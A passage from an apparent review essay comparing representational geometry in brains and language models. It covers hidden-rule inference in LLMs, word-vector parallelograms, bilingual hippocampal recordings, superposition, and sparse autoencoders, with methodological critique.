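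Face cells therefore use a general code at first, in which features affect a neuron similarly for faces and other objects. The later code is specific to faces and distinguishes them better. When Shi and colleagues reconstructed faces from many neurons, identification was more accurate with the later activity, although the early activity was better with only a few neurons. Explaining 90% of the variance took 91 dimensions for the later activity and 79 for the early activity. A readout trained on either period failed completely on the other.

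Reversing the sign of every neuron's response to every face, relative to that neuron's average, would not change PS or any of the distances between faces. The extra dimensions and better identification show that the arrangement of the faces changed as well.

A feedforward network, in which signals pass through each layer only once, has a single pattern of activity per layer for each picture, so no unit can prefer one end of a feature at first and the opposite end later. Shi and colleagues applied their analysis to AlexNet's units and found that the directions for faces and objects remained correlated, so the method does not create the difference seen in cortex. One could compare early neural activity with one layer and later activity with a deeper one, but a one-to-one match over the whole response is impossible because the same neurons carry both codes, whereas two layers consist of different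 units.

A recurrent network is a more natural comparison, because its units can change their activity over time. In Shi and colleagues' simulations, a simple circuit in which units inhibit one another reproduced the reversal. ML switched before AM, which suggests that neurons within ML cause the change there, without a signal from AM.

The switch also affects how to interpret the beta-VAE result. Higgins and colleagues counted each AM neuron's spikes from 50 to 350 milliseconds after a face appeared, a period that includes both codes. If a neuron's preference for a feature is +1 for 50 milliseconds and −1 for the next 150, its average preference is −0.5, weaker than at either time. The latent units may therefore match mainly the later code, which lasts longer. Repeating the analysis separately for early and late spikes would test this.

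Yang and colleagues also used one response per picture. Shi and colleagues found similar switches in IT neurons outside the face patches, but they were weaker and less consistent. The difference in PS between V4 and IT may therefore depend on which part of the response the recordings cover.

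## Do language models show the geometry found in human neurons?

Language models are networks that learn to predict the next word or part of a word. Researchers have compared them with human neurons in working out a hidden rule and in representing the meanings of words. These comparisons can be more direct than those for vision, because a person and a model can do the same task with the same words. Models and human neurons often arrange a set of items in similar ways, but the evidence that they keep the same coding directions across contexts is weaker.

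### The hidden-rule task as text

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Yunan Zeng and Yuwang Wang turned the hidden-rule task that Courellis and colleagues gave to epilepsy patients into text. Each session uses four made-up words, such as "baf" and "zir". The correct answer to each is "left" or "right" and earns 25 or 5 dollars, while a wrong answer earns nothing. After 15 to 32 trials, the rule changes without warning, and the correct answer reverses for all four words. Someone who infers the change can reverse every answer after one mistake, while someone who relearns each word separately has to make four mistakes.

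Zeng and Wang recruited 58 people online and kept the 41 who answered at least 80% of trials correctly. They recorded only these people's behaviour, so the comparison with neurons relies on the published results from the patients. The models were eleven versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and each did 30 sessions. These models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and inspect their activity. Zeng and Wang also tested a few proprietary models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but compared only their behaviour.

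A model's input listed all the trials so far, one per line, followed by the current word. The model's answer was whichever of "left" and "right" it gave the higher probability. Zeng and Wang dropped sessions in which the model did no better than chance just before the rule changes. They sorted the rest by applying the binomial test from the patient study to the first inference trial of each block, which is the first new word after the rule change has become apparent.

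In sessions that passed the test, accuracy fell to nearly zero on the first trial after a change. On the next trial, it recovered to over 90% in people and about 80% in models. Only 16.2% of the open-weight models' sessions passed. The share rose steeply with model size and had a correlation of 0.83 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

People passed much more often, but the 80% limit, which applied only to them, exaggerates their advantage. A block lasts 23.5 trials on average, so a person who relearned each word after a single mistake would score about 83%, and a few lapses of attention would take them below the limit. A person who inferred the rule would score about 96% and could lapse many more times before falling below it.

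The test also separates the sessions imperfectly, because many sessions "without inference" probably contained some inference or some guessing. Accuracy on the first inference trial averaged 45% across all sessions of the unmodified models. If it was about 80% in the sessions that passed, it must have been about 38% in the others, whereas pure relearning would give a figure near zero.

### What changes when a model infers the rule

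Zeng and Wang recorded each open-weight model's activity just before and just after the current word entered the input. They combined all the layers except the first and last, and used only trials that the model answered correctly. The table gives the results from after the word appeared. The readouts of context (the rule in force) were trained on two of the words and tested on the other two.

| | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
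|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy for context | 79% | 86% |
| CCGP for context | 75% | 85% |
| PS for context | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| CCGP for word identity | 99% | 99% |
| PS for word identity | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Suppose a change of rule moves the activity for each word by a shared vector plus a part specific to that word, and the specific parts are equally long and perpendicular to the shared vector and to one another. The cosine between two context arrows is then the fraction of their squared length that comes from the shared vector. Under these assumptions, the PS values imply that the shared vector accounts for half of the squared length in sessions with inference and 41% in the others, so the two groups differ in degree.

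Word identity was near its ceiling in both groups, as expected, since the word had just entered the input. The groups differed on context mainly in the highest third of the layers, where CCGP was 81% without inference and 92% with it. Zeng and Wang describe these layers as "hippocampal-like".

The models resemble the hippocampus least in the period before the word appears. In the patients, the hippocampus represented context much more clearly when they inferred successfully than when they did not. In the models, CCGP for context before the word was 88% in sessions without inference and 91% in sessions with it. PS differed more, at 0.60 and 0.70. A model can therefore have a highly generalizable code for the rule and still fail to apply the rule to a new word.

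When Zeng and Wang held out conditions the same way as Bernardi and colleagues, CCGP for context in sessions with inference fell from 91% to 67% after the word appeared. This result is at least as similar to the monkeys' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, where context stopped being abstract when an image appeared, as to the hippocampus, where it stayed abstract.

Part of the fall may come from the method. It leaves out one condition from each context, and in 12 of the 16 possible choices the two omitted conditions involve different words. The readout may then train on "baf" only under rule 2, learn that "baf" goes with rule 2, and misclassify "baf" under rule 1. This can't happen before the word appears. The method behind the table trains on the same words under both rules, which may be why it gives 85% for the same activity.

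### Why the rule was so easy to read

A patient has to remember which rule applies, but a model's input contains the whole history of trials. Once a model has learned both sets of answers, the last line of that history is often enough to identify the rule. The history also shows the correct answer to every past trial, even when the model got it wrong. After the rule changes, a patient sees a reward of zero and has to work out that the other answer was right, whereas the model is shown the correct answer under the new rule.

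Walters's objection to the monkey experiment, that context is hard to distinguish from time, applies here too. Successive trials in a block share much of their recent text and occupy similar positions in the input, so activity might differ between blocks for reasons unrelated to the rule. Like a drifting firing rate, these differences could produce parallel context arrows even in a model that doesn't represent the rule. The analysis holds out conditions but not blocks. Training a readout on some blocks and testing it on others would show whether these differences explain the result.

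Model size also complicates the comparison between sessions with and without inference. Larger models passed the behavioural test more often, and they also had a higher PS for context before the word appeared. The significance test shuffles the inference labels across all sessions, so part of the difference could come from model size. Comparing only sessions of the same model would remove this problem.

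Zeng and Wang make one comparison within sessions. In sessions with inference, context was less abstract on trials the model got wrong, especially as measured by PS. But errors are most common on the first trial after the rule changes, when the input still contains no sign of the new rule. Activity on that trial should match the old rule whether or not the code for context is abstract.

### Training a model to have parallel arrows

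Two interventions provide stronger evidence than these correlations. In one, Zeng and Wang fine-tuned the models (trained them further) to predict the answers and rewards in sessions of the task, then tested them with new made-up words. In the other, they grouped the trials into eight conditions by context, answer and reward, and trained the models only to make each variable's four arrows closer to parallel, without training them to predict anything.

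| | Original models | Trained to predict | Trained for parallel arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with inference | 16.2% | 76.1% | 43.2% |
| Accuracy on the first inference trial | 45% | 77% | 63% |

Training on prediction also raised PS for context from 0.48 to 0.64 and CCGP from 59% to 67%. Ito and colleagues likewise found, in much smaller networks, that practice with a task can improve both parallelism and generalization. The fact that both improve doesn't show that either one causes the other.

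The result for parallel arrows is more surprising, because that training did not directly reward correct answers. Applying the loss to only the lowest third of the layers raised accuracy on the first inference trial by 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Applying it to the middle third raised accuracy by 17 points, and applying it to the highest third raised accuracy by 21 points.

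This comes closer than any of the brain experiments to changing how information is arranged without changing how much there is. But it doesn't fully separate the two, because the loss uses the true context of every trial. If a model hardly represents the rule, the arrows between its averages for the two contexts consist mostly of noise and can't be parallel. A model can therefore lower the loss by extracting the rule from the history more reliably, so the models may have learned more about the rule as well as a better format for it. A useful control would be to train a model to make context decodable separately for each word, with no reward for parallel arrows. If inference improved equally, the parallel arrows would not be the cause.

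The two interventions also show that more parallelism does not guarantee more accurate inference. When Zeng and Wang applied the loss to the highest layers, PS there reached about 0.87, but accuracy on the first inference trial was only about 66%. Training on prediction gave 77% accuracy with a PS of 0.64. The two PS values come from different sets of layers, so they are only roughly comparable.

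In the original models, the higher layers represented context more abstractly as a session went on, even though no weights changed. The theories of gradient descent described earlier can't directly explain this change. The models must have learned how to form such a representation during their original training, much as the patients who were told the rules must have relied on earlier learning.

These models are well behind those of late 2026. The Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models date from 2024 and the proprietary ones from 2025. The open-weight models also had to answer in one word, without writing out their reasoning. Since inference became more frequent with model size, the low rate of 16.2% is a poor guide to what current models can do. A model that reasons in writing may not need an abstract code for the rule, because it could write the rule down and refer back to it.

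### Parallelograms in word vectors

Researchers found parallel arrows between words before today's language models existed. They represented each word by a single fixed vector, called a word embedding, which a program learned from the words that tend to occur nearby. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", so the four words roughly form a parallelogram. *A unified neural representation model for spatial and conceptual computations* draws its test questions from a widely used set of 19,544 such analogies that Tomas Mikolov compiled. A program normally passes if "queen" is the word nearest to the result, excluding the three in the question, so the arrows need only be roughly parallel.

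That model also shows how an analogy might work with disentangled units. It represents each word as a combination of units for separate concepts and solves an analogy by replacing some of them. Going from "king" to "queen", for example, could mean replacing the units for "male" with those for "female" and keeping the units for royalty. The model does about as well on the analogies as ordinary word embeddings, whose units don't represent separate concepts.

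Word embeddings can form parallelograms without being trained to. Torii, Maeda and Hidaka (2024), in *Distributional hypothesis as isomorphism between word-word co-occurrence and analogical parallelograms*, propose that the parallelograms are already present in the statistics of the text. Suppose "she" is ten times as common near "woman" as near "man", and also ten times as common near "queen" as near "king". Suppose too that "crown" is thirty times as common near "king" and "queen" as near "man" and "woman". If we plot the logarithms of these frequencies, with one axis for "she" and one for "crown", the four words form a rectangle before any network is trained.

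People and language models both learn from language, so if the parallelograms are in the language, both could acquire them by tracking which words occur together, even if they have little else in common.

### Parallelograms in human neurons

In *A geometric foundation for word meaning in the brain*, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same structure in single neurons recorded from the hippocampus, anterior cingulate cortex and orbitofrontal cortex while people listened to podcasts. They found consistent directions in all three regions across fifteen types of analogy, including gender, number and opposites.

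Pronouns allow a more demanding test because they vary in several ways at once. If the arrow from "I" to "me" is the same as the arrow from "we" to "us", the four words form a parallelogram. Adding the case and number arrows to "I", in either order, then gives "us". Zhu and colleagues found this pattern for case, number, person and possession together, and describe the arrangement as a prism. It is the linguistic counterpart of the box that Bernardi and colleagues used as their model of perfect abstraction.

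The neurons were partly specialized. Those most involved in one type of analogy tended to be less involved in others, which puts the population between a disentangled code and one in which every neuron mixes everything. Plural nouns had a more consistent direction in the hippocampus, while verb endings had a more consistent direction in the anterior cingulate. These regional differences need careful interpretation because the number of neurons and their noise affect how consistent a direction appears.

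In natural speech, a word's meaning is often correlated with its sound and position, which makes their effects on neurons hard to separate. Most English plurals end in an "s" sound, so a consistent vector from singular to plural could reflect sound. "I" and "he" usually come before the verb and "me" and "him" after it, so a vector for grammatical case could reflect word order. Belanger, Franch and colleagues (2025) tested this for case, using several hundred hippocampal neurons in people listening to stories. Case shifted the population's activity by a consistent vector even after they controlled for word order and for features of meaning that predict case, such as whether a word refers to something alive.

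*A Shared Neural Mechanism for Abstract Grammatical Computations across Languages in Bilinguals* (Chen and Blanco-Elorrieta, 2026) studied plurals with an experiment designed to separate grammatical number from sound. Spanish–English bilinguals produced singular and plural nouns in both languages while the researchers measured the magnetic fields around their heads. This method tracks brain activity millisecond by millisecond, but it can't show the coding directions of individual neurons.

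An earlier paper, *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language*, reported a broader resemblance. Dense electrode arrays in the inferior frontal gyrus, a language area, recorded activity that shared geometric patterns with a language model's vectors for the same words. Nastase (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, extends this idea to a general account in which a high-dimensional space captures the patterns of language without explicit rules. The results on pronouns fit this account, since grammatical changes such as case behave geometrically like differences in meaning such as gender. But they would also fit a brain that applies explicit rules and represents the outcome as a consistent shift in activity.

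### English and Spanish in the same neurons

In *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations* (*Cell*, 2026), Xinyuan Yan and colleagues found that bilingual people's semantic representations in English and Spanish have the same shape but lie in different directions. They recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons in four epilepsy patients who had learned both languages by about the age of five.

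All four patients listened to matched stories and podcasts in both languages. Two of them also read 99 matched phrases aloud and held conversations lasting 32 to 99 minutes (Dolan, 2026, *Bilingual brains use a shared neural map to translate meaning across languages*).

A handful of neurons in every hundred responded similarly to a word and its translation, such as "earth" and "tierra", according to Yan (2026) in *The tower that never fell*. Most neurons preferred different kinds of words in the two languages. Yet the distances between words were similar, so if the activity for two English words was far apart, the activity for their Spanish translations tended to be far apart as well. Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* reports that this remained true when the researchers removed the neurons that responded alike to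 translations.

Two made-up neurons show how this can happen. The table gives their firing rates relative to their averages, in spikes per second.

| | Friends | Door | Amigos (friends) | Puerta (door) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | +5 | −5 | +5 | −5 |
| Neuron 2 | +5 | −5 | −5 | +5 |

Both neurons are equally active in both languages, and the two words are equally far apart in each. But the arrow from "door" to "friends" is perpendicular to the arrow from "puerta" to "amigos". A readout trained on the English words adds the two neurons' rates, which gives zero for both Spanish words.

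Meaning in this example is therefore not abstract with respect to language, by the definition used for the hidden-rule experiments, and a downstream neuron would need different weights for English and Spanish. Yan and colleagues suggest that this separation helps keep the languages from interfering with each other. The rotation in the recordings may be smaller than 90 degrees, which would allow some transfer between the languages.

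A rotation that matches one set of points to another is easy to find when there are many neurons. With 100 neurons, a rotation has 4,950 adjustable angles, so a good fit to the words used to find it would be weak evidence. Dolan describes a stronger result, in which a rotation found with some words also predicted the activity for a Spanish word left out of the fitting.

Even so, the match could also arise if the brain had learned a separate map of meaning for each language, using the same neurons, rather than one map that both languages share. English and Spanish describe the same world, so words with related meanings occur together in both. The distances in separate maps would therefore still match, but the directions would probably differ, because nothing would have aligned them. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*,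 found that language models trained on entirely different languages learn similar arrangements of words, especially in their middle layers, so separate learning is evidently enough to produce a matching geometry.

A learning experiment could tell the two possibilities apart. Researchers could teach a bilingual person a new fact in English alone, such as that a certain plant is poisonous. If the brain has a single map, the activity for the plant's Spanish name should immediately move closer to the activity for other poisonous things. If it has two similar maps, the activity for the Spanish name should stay where it was until the person uses the new fact in Spanish.

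Distances between words can also match across languages for reasons other than meaning. A word and its translation usually have the same part of speech and similar frequency, and many English and Spanish words sound alike. Comparing less closely related languages would reduce the similarity in sound. *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (Chen, 2026) found largely shared representations, with finer differences between the languages, in functional MRI scans of English–Chinese bilinguals reading stories. Zada and colleagues studied speakers of English, Chinese and French, and found that a model fitted to brain activity in speakers of one language could predict activity in speakers of another. Neither study measured single neurons, so neither can show whether neurons' coding directions rotate between these languages as they do between English and Spanish.

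The hippocampal sample is also very small, with only four patients. One was under general anaesthesia after surgeons had removed part of the temporal lobe, although that patient's results largely matched those of the others.

Yan and colleagues compared the hippocampus with multilingual BERT (mBERT), a small language model from 2018 trained on text in many languages. Like the hippocampus, mBERT had similar distances between words in English and Spanish but different readout directions. Its map of words also resembled the one in the hippocampus, though Yan notes that mBERT relied more on spelling, such as the letters that "universe" and "universo" share. Benjamin Hayden, one of the senior researchers, told Baylor College of Medicine that AI and the brain may be converging on similar solutions, but that this doesn't mean AI works exactly like the brain. The statistics of the two languages could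 produce much the same result in both systems.

### How tasks and contexts move concepts

Matching distances in different directions also appear within a single language when a model uses a concept for different tasks. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied the digits 1 to 9 in the models BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training in mathematics. They placed each digit in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, order and properties such as being odd or prime, then recorded each model's activity for the digit.

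To compare two tasks, they shifted, rotated and rescaled one set of nine points to fit the other as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch averaged about 0.010, where 0 is a perfect fit. When they shuffled the digits, the mismatch was between 0.077 and 0.273. The arrangement of the digits was therefore much the same in each task.

In the mathematical model, different tasks largely used different directions of activity. Hu and colleagues found the main directions for one task and measured how much of the variance for another task fell along them. The share was under 20% for most pairs of tasks and only about 40% for the closest pair, naming the number before and naming the number after. A readout of size trained in one task would therefore need new weights for most of the others.

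Shuffling the digits is a lenient comparison. If each task arranges the digits in order along a line, any two tasks will fit well after a rotation, and almost any shuffle will make the fit worse. The result shows that the models keep the digits in order across tasks, but it is weaker evidence of any finer structure. Hu and colleagues also report correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between tasks after fitting a linear map, with no shuffled comparison. Such correlations can be high by chance when there are few data points. If there were 45 points per task and the analysis kept 15 dimensions, unrelated data would have an average squared correlation of about 0.34.

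The angles between properties also need a baseline. Odd and even digits from 1 to 9 have the same average, 5, so there is no reason for the direction for odd against even to be related to the direction for size. Hu and colleagues found that the two were 88.8 degrees apart. Prime numbers in this range are smaller on average than composite ones (4.25 against 6.75), and the direction for prime against composite was closer to the direction for size, at 68.8 degrees. These angles match the relations among the numbers themselves, so they don't show that the model separates the properties to prevent interference.

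Surrounding text moves concepts in a similar way. *Representational Geometry Reveals How Context Structures Concept Spaces in Language Models* treats each concept as a cloud of points and measures how the clouds shift when the context changes, in six families of models with 500 million to 30 billion parameters. Any differences between the concepts' shifts are the interaction part that lowers PS.

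The shifts differed systematically from concept to concept. They were related, for example, to how concrete a concept is, and the pattern of shifts in one model predicted shifts in others better than chance. Some of what lowers PS in a language model is therefore meaningful structure common to many models, rather than noise around a perfect box.

The shifts themselves can carry information. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) gave models lists of words that shared an unstated concept and measured how each list shifted the activity. Lists with the same concept produced more similar shifts than lists with different concepts, even when they shared no words. This is a noisy form of generalization across contexts. In the middle and late layers, capturing 80% of the variance took between 50 and 250 dimensions.

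Language models may encode some variables along curves rather than straight lines. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.2 encodes quantities it infers from its input along curved surfaces. Shifting the model's activity along the curve changed the intended quantity with fewer side effects than shifting it in a straight line, which often took it off the surface. The hidden-rule task could not have revealed such curvature, because its two rules give only two points for each word, and two points always lie on a straight line.

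## What does mixing mean for reading features in a network?

Interpretability researchers try to describe a network's activity in terms of features, which are properties of the input such as "is in French" or "mentions a dog". They can't read these off individual units, because many units respond to several unrelated things. They call such units polysemantic, and neuroscientists would call them mixed. Whether the two words describe the same phenomenon matters in practice, because the best way to find a feature depends on why the units respond to several things.

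### Three features in two dimensions

The best-known explanation for polysemantic units is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes small ReLU networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. They can do this when the features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three features: dogs, bridges and French text. Each feature has a direction of length 1, and the activity is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so the layer spaces the three evenly, 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two directions is −0.5. A readout that takes the dot product of the activity with the "dog" direction picks up an extra −0.5, which researchers call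 interference, for each other feature present.

| Features present | Readouts for dog, bridge, French | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Dog and bridge | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the ReLU removes all the interference. With two, the readout still shows the right features, but at half strength. With all three, the directions cancel, and no readout could distinguish this input from one with no features. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, the ReLU readout leaves about 0.5% of a feature's variance unexplained, while the best linear readout leaves a third unexplained, however rare the features are.

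In their survey of this field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore use a two-part definition that doesn't mention single units. The feature directions must overlap, and a single readout must recover every feature to a stated accuracy.

### Superposition and mixed selectivity

Units can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, neurons C and D in the earlier table represent only two variables, along perpendicular directions that don't line up with either neuron. Linear mixing therefore doesn't require more features than neurons. Nonlinear mixing adds directions for combinations of variables, so it uses more dimensions than there are variables.

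| | Linear mixing (neurons C and D) | Nonlinear mixing (tetrahedron) | Superposition (dog, bridge, French) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables or features | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Dimensions | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Can a linear readout recover each one fully, without noise? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can a linear readout solve XOR of the two variables? | No | Yes | Not applicable |

The contrast depends on what counts as a feature. If every combination of twenty two-valued variables is a feature, a population of neurons may have to superpose them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes something similar in language models, whose early layers have to recognize phrases such as "social security". Several neurons respond to this phrase. Each also responds to many other things, but these differ from neuron to neuron, so their summed activity is higher for "social security" than for anything else. Recognizing the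 phrase requires nonlinear mixing of its two words, and sharing the neurons among many phrases is superposition. An idealized model of this arrangement predicts large input weights and strongly negative biases. A strongly negative bias acts as a high threshold, which also produced nonlinear mixing in the earlier example with random connections.

Shi and colleagues argue in their survey that any comparison of superposition with mixed selectivity must specify the statistics of the features, the permitted readout and the computation. In a typical experiment on mixed selectivity, every variable has a value on every trial (an object always has some colour and shape, for example), whereas in models of superposition most features are absent most of the time. Neuroscientists usually assume a linear readout, but the toy networks used to model superposition need a threshold to remove interference.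 Neuroscientists also claim that the benefit of nonlinear mixing is that a readout can classify combinations of variables, while superposition is useful if a readout can recover each feature separately.

These benefits can conflict, because mixing can give a population more dimensions for classifying combinations of features while making the individual features harder to recover. The survey cites a 2015 analysis by Orhan and Ma of neurons that average their responses to two stimuli. This averaging made the separate stimuli harder to recover, and it reduced accuracy more than halving the neurons' gain did.

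Polysemantic units have other possible causes. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as a cause of only some polysemantic units, which also appear in networks with more dimensions than they need. Some units may only seem polysemantic because one word can have several meanings. A unit that responds to texts about lenders and to texts about riversides may just be responding to the word "bank". In models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) found in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that activity overlapped consistently more for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a large trained network.

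### Polysemantic neurons in the human hippocampus

The Baylor group that recorded from bilingual patients has argued that the brain uses superposition too. *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) describes recordings of 498 hippocampal neurons in 15 epilepsy patients who listened to 47 minutes of podcasts (7,346 words). The researchers fitted a model that predicts each neuron's response to a noun from 100 components of the noun's GPT-2 vector, then used it to predict the neuron's responses to 50,000 nouns.

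The predicted responses typically had several separate peaks, and the nouns with the highest predictions for a neuron tended to be more varied than randomly chosen nouns. The researchers also split the population's activity into 13 patterns and looked at the words that engaged each one most. These words were related in meaning for one pattern, no more or less related than random words for eight, and significantly less related for four. So the patterns usually combined words from different categories of meaning.

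Simulated "concept cells", which respond to a single person or thing, had much narrower responses, and their activity hardly reflected the similarities between words in GPT-2.

Yan and Hayden conclude that the results support superposition. Language has suitable statistics, since it involves a very large number of concepts and few occur in any one sentence. But the study doesn't compare the number of features with the number of available dimensions, and it doesn't show that a readout can recover each feature despite interference. The hippocampus has many millions of neurons, so it may have room for the concepts in a podcast without superposition, although noise could make the number of usable dimensions much smaller.

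The fitted model could also make a neuron look polysemantic without superposition. It weights and adds 100 components, so it gives each neuron one preferred direction in the space of meanings. If each of a neuron's top nouns has a cosine of 0.3 with this direction and is otherwise random, the cosine between two of these nouns averages only 0.09, and they would seem almost unrelated. Almost any direction would give a list of nouns like this, including the directions of neurons that mix a few perpendicular features linearly.

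This doesn't explain why the top nouns were more varied than random ones. Nouns far out in any direction may tend to be unusual, and therefore far from one another. Comparing each neuron's top nouns with those for random directions in the same space would test this. The researchers did repeat the analysis with a sparser model, to check that their method wasn't creating distributed codes, and got the same results. GPT-2's vectors may also contain superposition themselves. *Disentangling Superpositions* points out that different combinations of meanings can then predict brain activity equally well, so the fitted weights don't identify what a neuron responds to.

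The evidence for nonlinear mixing is more direct. A model predicted activity better when it allowed the preceding words to change a neuron's response to meaning, rather than only raise or lower its firing rate. About a quarter of the neurons showed an effect of meaning only in the model with this interaction. Tuning also differed between stories, but the distances between words were correlated across stories (0.21, compared with about zero for mismatched words).

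The researchers also report generalization, but they measured CCGP in an unusual way, training readouts on a random 70% of the words and testing them on the other 30%. This shows that a readout extends to new words, but not that it transfers from one story to another, where the tuning of single neurons changed.

Other recordings suggest more specialization. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026) attributes memory for an item in its context to the coordinated activity of separate populations of neurons in the medial temporal lobe. Yan and Hayden suggest that the type of experiment matters, because pictures of single people or things favour dedicated neurons, while natural speech introduces thousands of concepts in quick succession. Recording the same neurons in both situations would test this.

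### Labels on units and probes

Researchers often label a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most. This works badly when the code is rotated. Neurons D and E in the earlier table would both get the label "red square", although D is half of a perfectly abstract code for colour and shape. The survey by Shi and colleagues also cites Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that the inputs that most activate a random direction in a language model look coherent about as often as those that most activate a unit. A convincing list of examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit is a meaningful part of the code.

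Linear probes avoid this problem because they can use any direction. But a probe trained in one context can fail in another when PS is low. Superposition can cause a similar failure even when PS is 1. In the example with three features, adding "dog" always moves the activity by the same vector, so the coding directions for "dog" are parallel. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for "dog" on inputs without the other two features. Its readout is 0 without a dog and 1 with one, so its threshold is 0.5. If a bridge is also present, these values drop to −0.5 and 0.5, which puts inputs with a dog exactly on the threshold. If French text is present too, they drop to −1 and 0, and the probe misses every dog. As in the parallelogram problem, the probe fails because its threshold is wrong, even though its direction is right.

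Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, stress that a network can encode a concept linearly even when a linear probe can't recover it. When 100 of a million concepts are present at once, they estimate that recovering them takes about 920 dimensions with a suitable nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical language model's layer has about 4,000. The estimates ignore constant factors and assume a favourable arrangement of directions, but the gap is large enough that a failed probe doesn't prove that a concept is missing.

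### Recovering features from superposition

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, propose recovering features in three steps. The first is a theoretical argument that networks trained to classify represent the underlying features up to a linear transformation. Sparse coding then looks for a dictionary of directions, a few of which account for each pattern of activity. Finally, because nobody knows the true features, the researcher measures how interpretable the recovered ones are. In earlier work they cite, people correctly picked the odd word out of a group 57% of the time when the groups came from ordinary word vectors and 71% when they came from sparse codes.

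They support the linearity assumption with an experiment on images. Adding a vision network's activity for an elephant to its activity for a pink ball gave roughly its activity for a picture of both. They also found that "pink" moved the activity in a similar direction for a ball and an elephant, which is what a high PS means.

A perfectly additive code, however, would produce the same activity for a pink elephant with a ball and an elephant with a pink ball, because both are the sum of "pink", "elephant" and "ball". Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, describe a similar confusion in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. When they paired the caption "a green square" with a picture of a red square and a green circle, the parts of the picture that most affected the match included both objects. They attribute such errors to superposition,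 because single units in CLIP respond to several shapes and colours. But they found only a weak correlation between shared units and errors, and a rotated code would also have shared units. An additive code would cause the confusion even if every feature had its own perpendicular direction. A network needs some nonlinear mixing of colour with shape or position to avoid it.

Sparse autoencoders are the most widely used tool for finding such a dictionary. An encoder turns the network's activity into a long list of feature activations, most of them zero. A decoder then reconstructs the activity by adding up one direction per feature, each scaled by that feature's activation. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations.

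The strongest evidence in favour of sparse autoencoders comes from large models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each word or part of a word. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to more abstract concepts such as sarcasm or errors in code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. Changing a feature's activation changed the model's output in ways that fitted the feature's label. But the reconstructions may have missed up to 35% of the variance in the model's activations, and about 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million words and word parts.

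### When "red square" gets its own feature

The penalty on activations can favour features that the population doesn't have. Suppose red and blue lie at +1 and −1 along one axis, and squares and circles lie at +1 and −1 along a perpendicular axis. An autoencoder with separate features for "red" and "square" needs two activations of 1 to reconstruct the red square, a total of 2. With a single feature that points directly at the red square, it needs one activation of 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the combined feature because its total activation is smaller. But PS is 1, and the population has no extra direction for combinations.

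Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. They trained a network with two hidden units on data with two sets of two features, like two colours and two shapes. The network placed the two features in each set at opposite ends of a line, which gives the same square. Autoencoders trained on the network's activity mostly learned the corners. When three-quarters of the examples contained only one feature, such as a colour without a shape, more autoencoders learned the separate features, but still not reliably.

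The experiment has an important weakness. Each input in the first data set was one of the four pairs, with both features equally strong. A reader commenting on the post argued that this made the pairs the real features of the data, and one of the researchers agreed. The effect may also shrink when there are more features. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations but only 20 separate features, so a limited dictionary can represent the data more efficiently with the separate features. Each combination is also rare.

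There is other evidence against these autoencoders. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18% to 36% of the features they examined blended different senses of a word. The survey by Shi and colleagues cites work in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points during training scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a curve in a language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". An autoencoder represented this curve with 23 features, and automatic labelling gave them descriptions such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'" that don't mention rhyme. Goodfire still considers the method valuable for breaking down activity on a large scale.

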